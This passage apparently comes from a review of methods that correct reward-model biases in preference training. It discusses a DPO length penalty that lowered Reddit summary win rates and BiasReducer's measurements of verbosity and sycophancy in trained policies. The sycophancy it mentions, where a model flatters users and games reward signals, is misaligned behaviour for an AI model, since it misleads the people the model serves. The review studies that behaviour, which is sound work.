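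The reviewers devised this strict standard themselves. A paper that fails it may still describe a correction that works, and the twelve with better policies are evidence of benefit. Some of the classifications are also debatable. One of the five cases of falling quality is a length penalty for DPO, which lowered the win rate on Reddit summaries from about 56% to 45%. Its developers said the drop was not statistically significant, but the reviewers calculated that it was significant.

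BiasReducer is not among the 30, but it comes closer to the standard than most of them because Liu and colleagues measured quality, verbosity and sycophancy in two trained policies. They did not report the policies' stated confidence or factual accuracy alongside these ratings, so the same test could have missed the damage that the length penalty caused.
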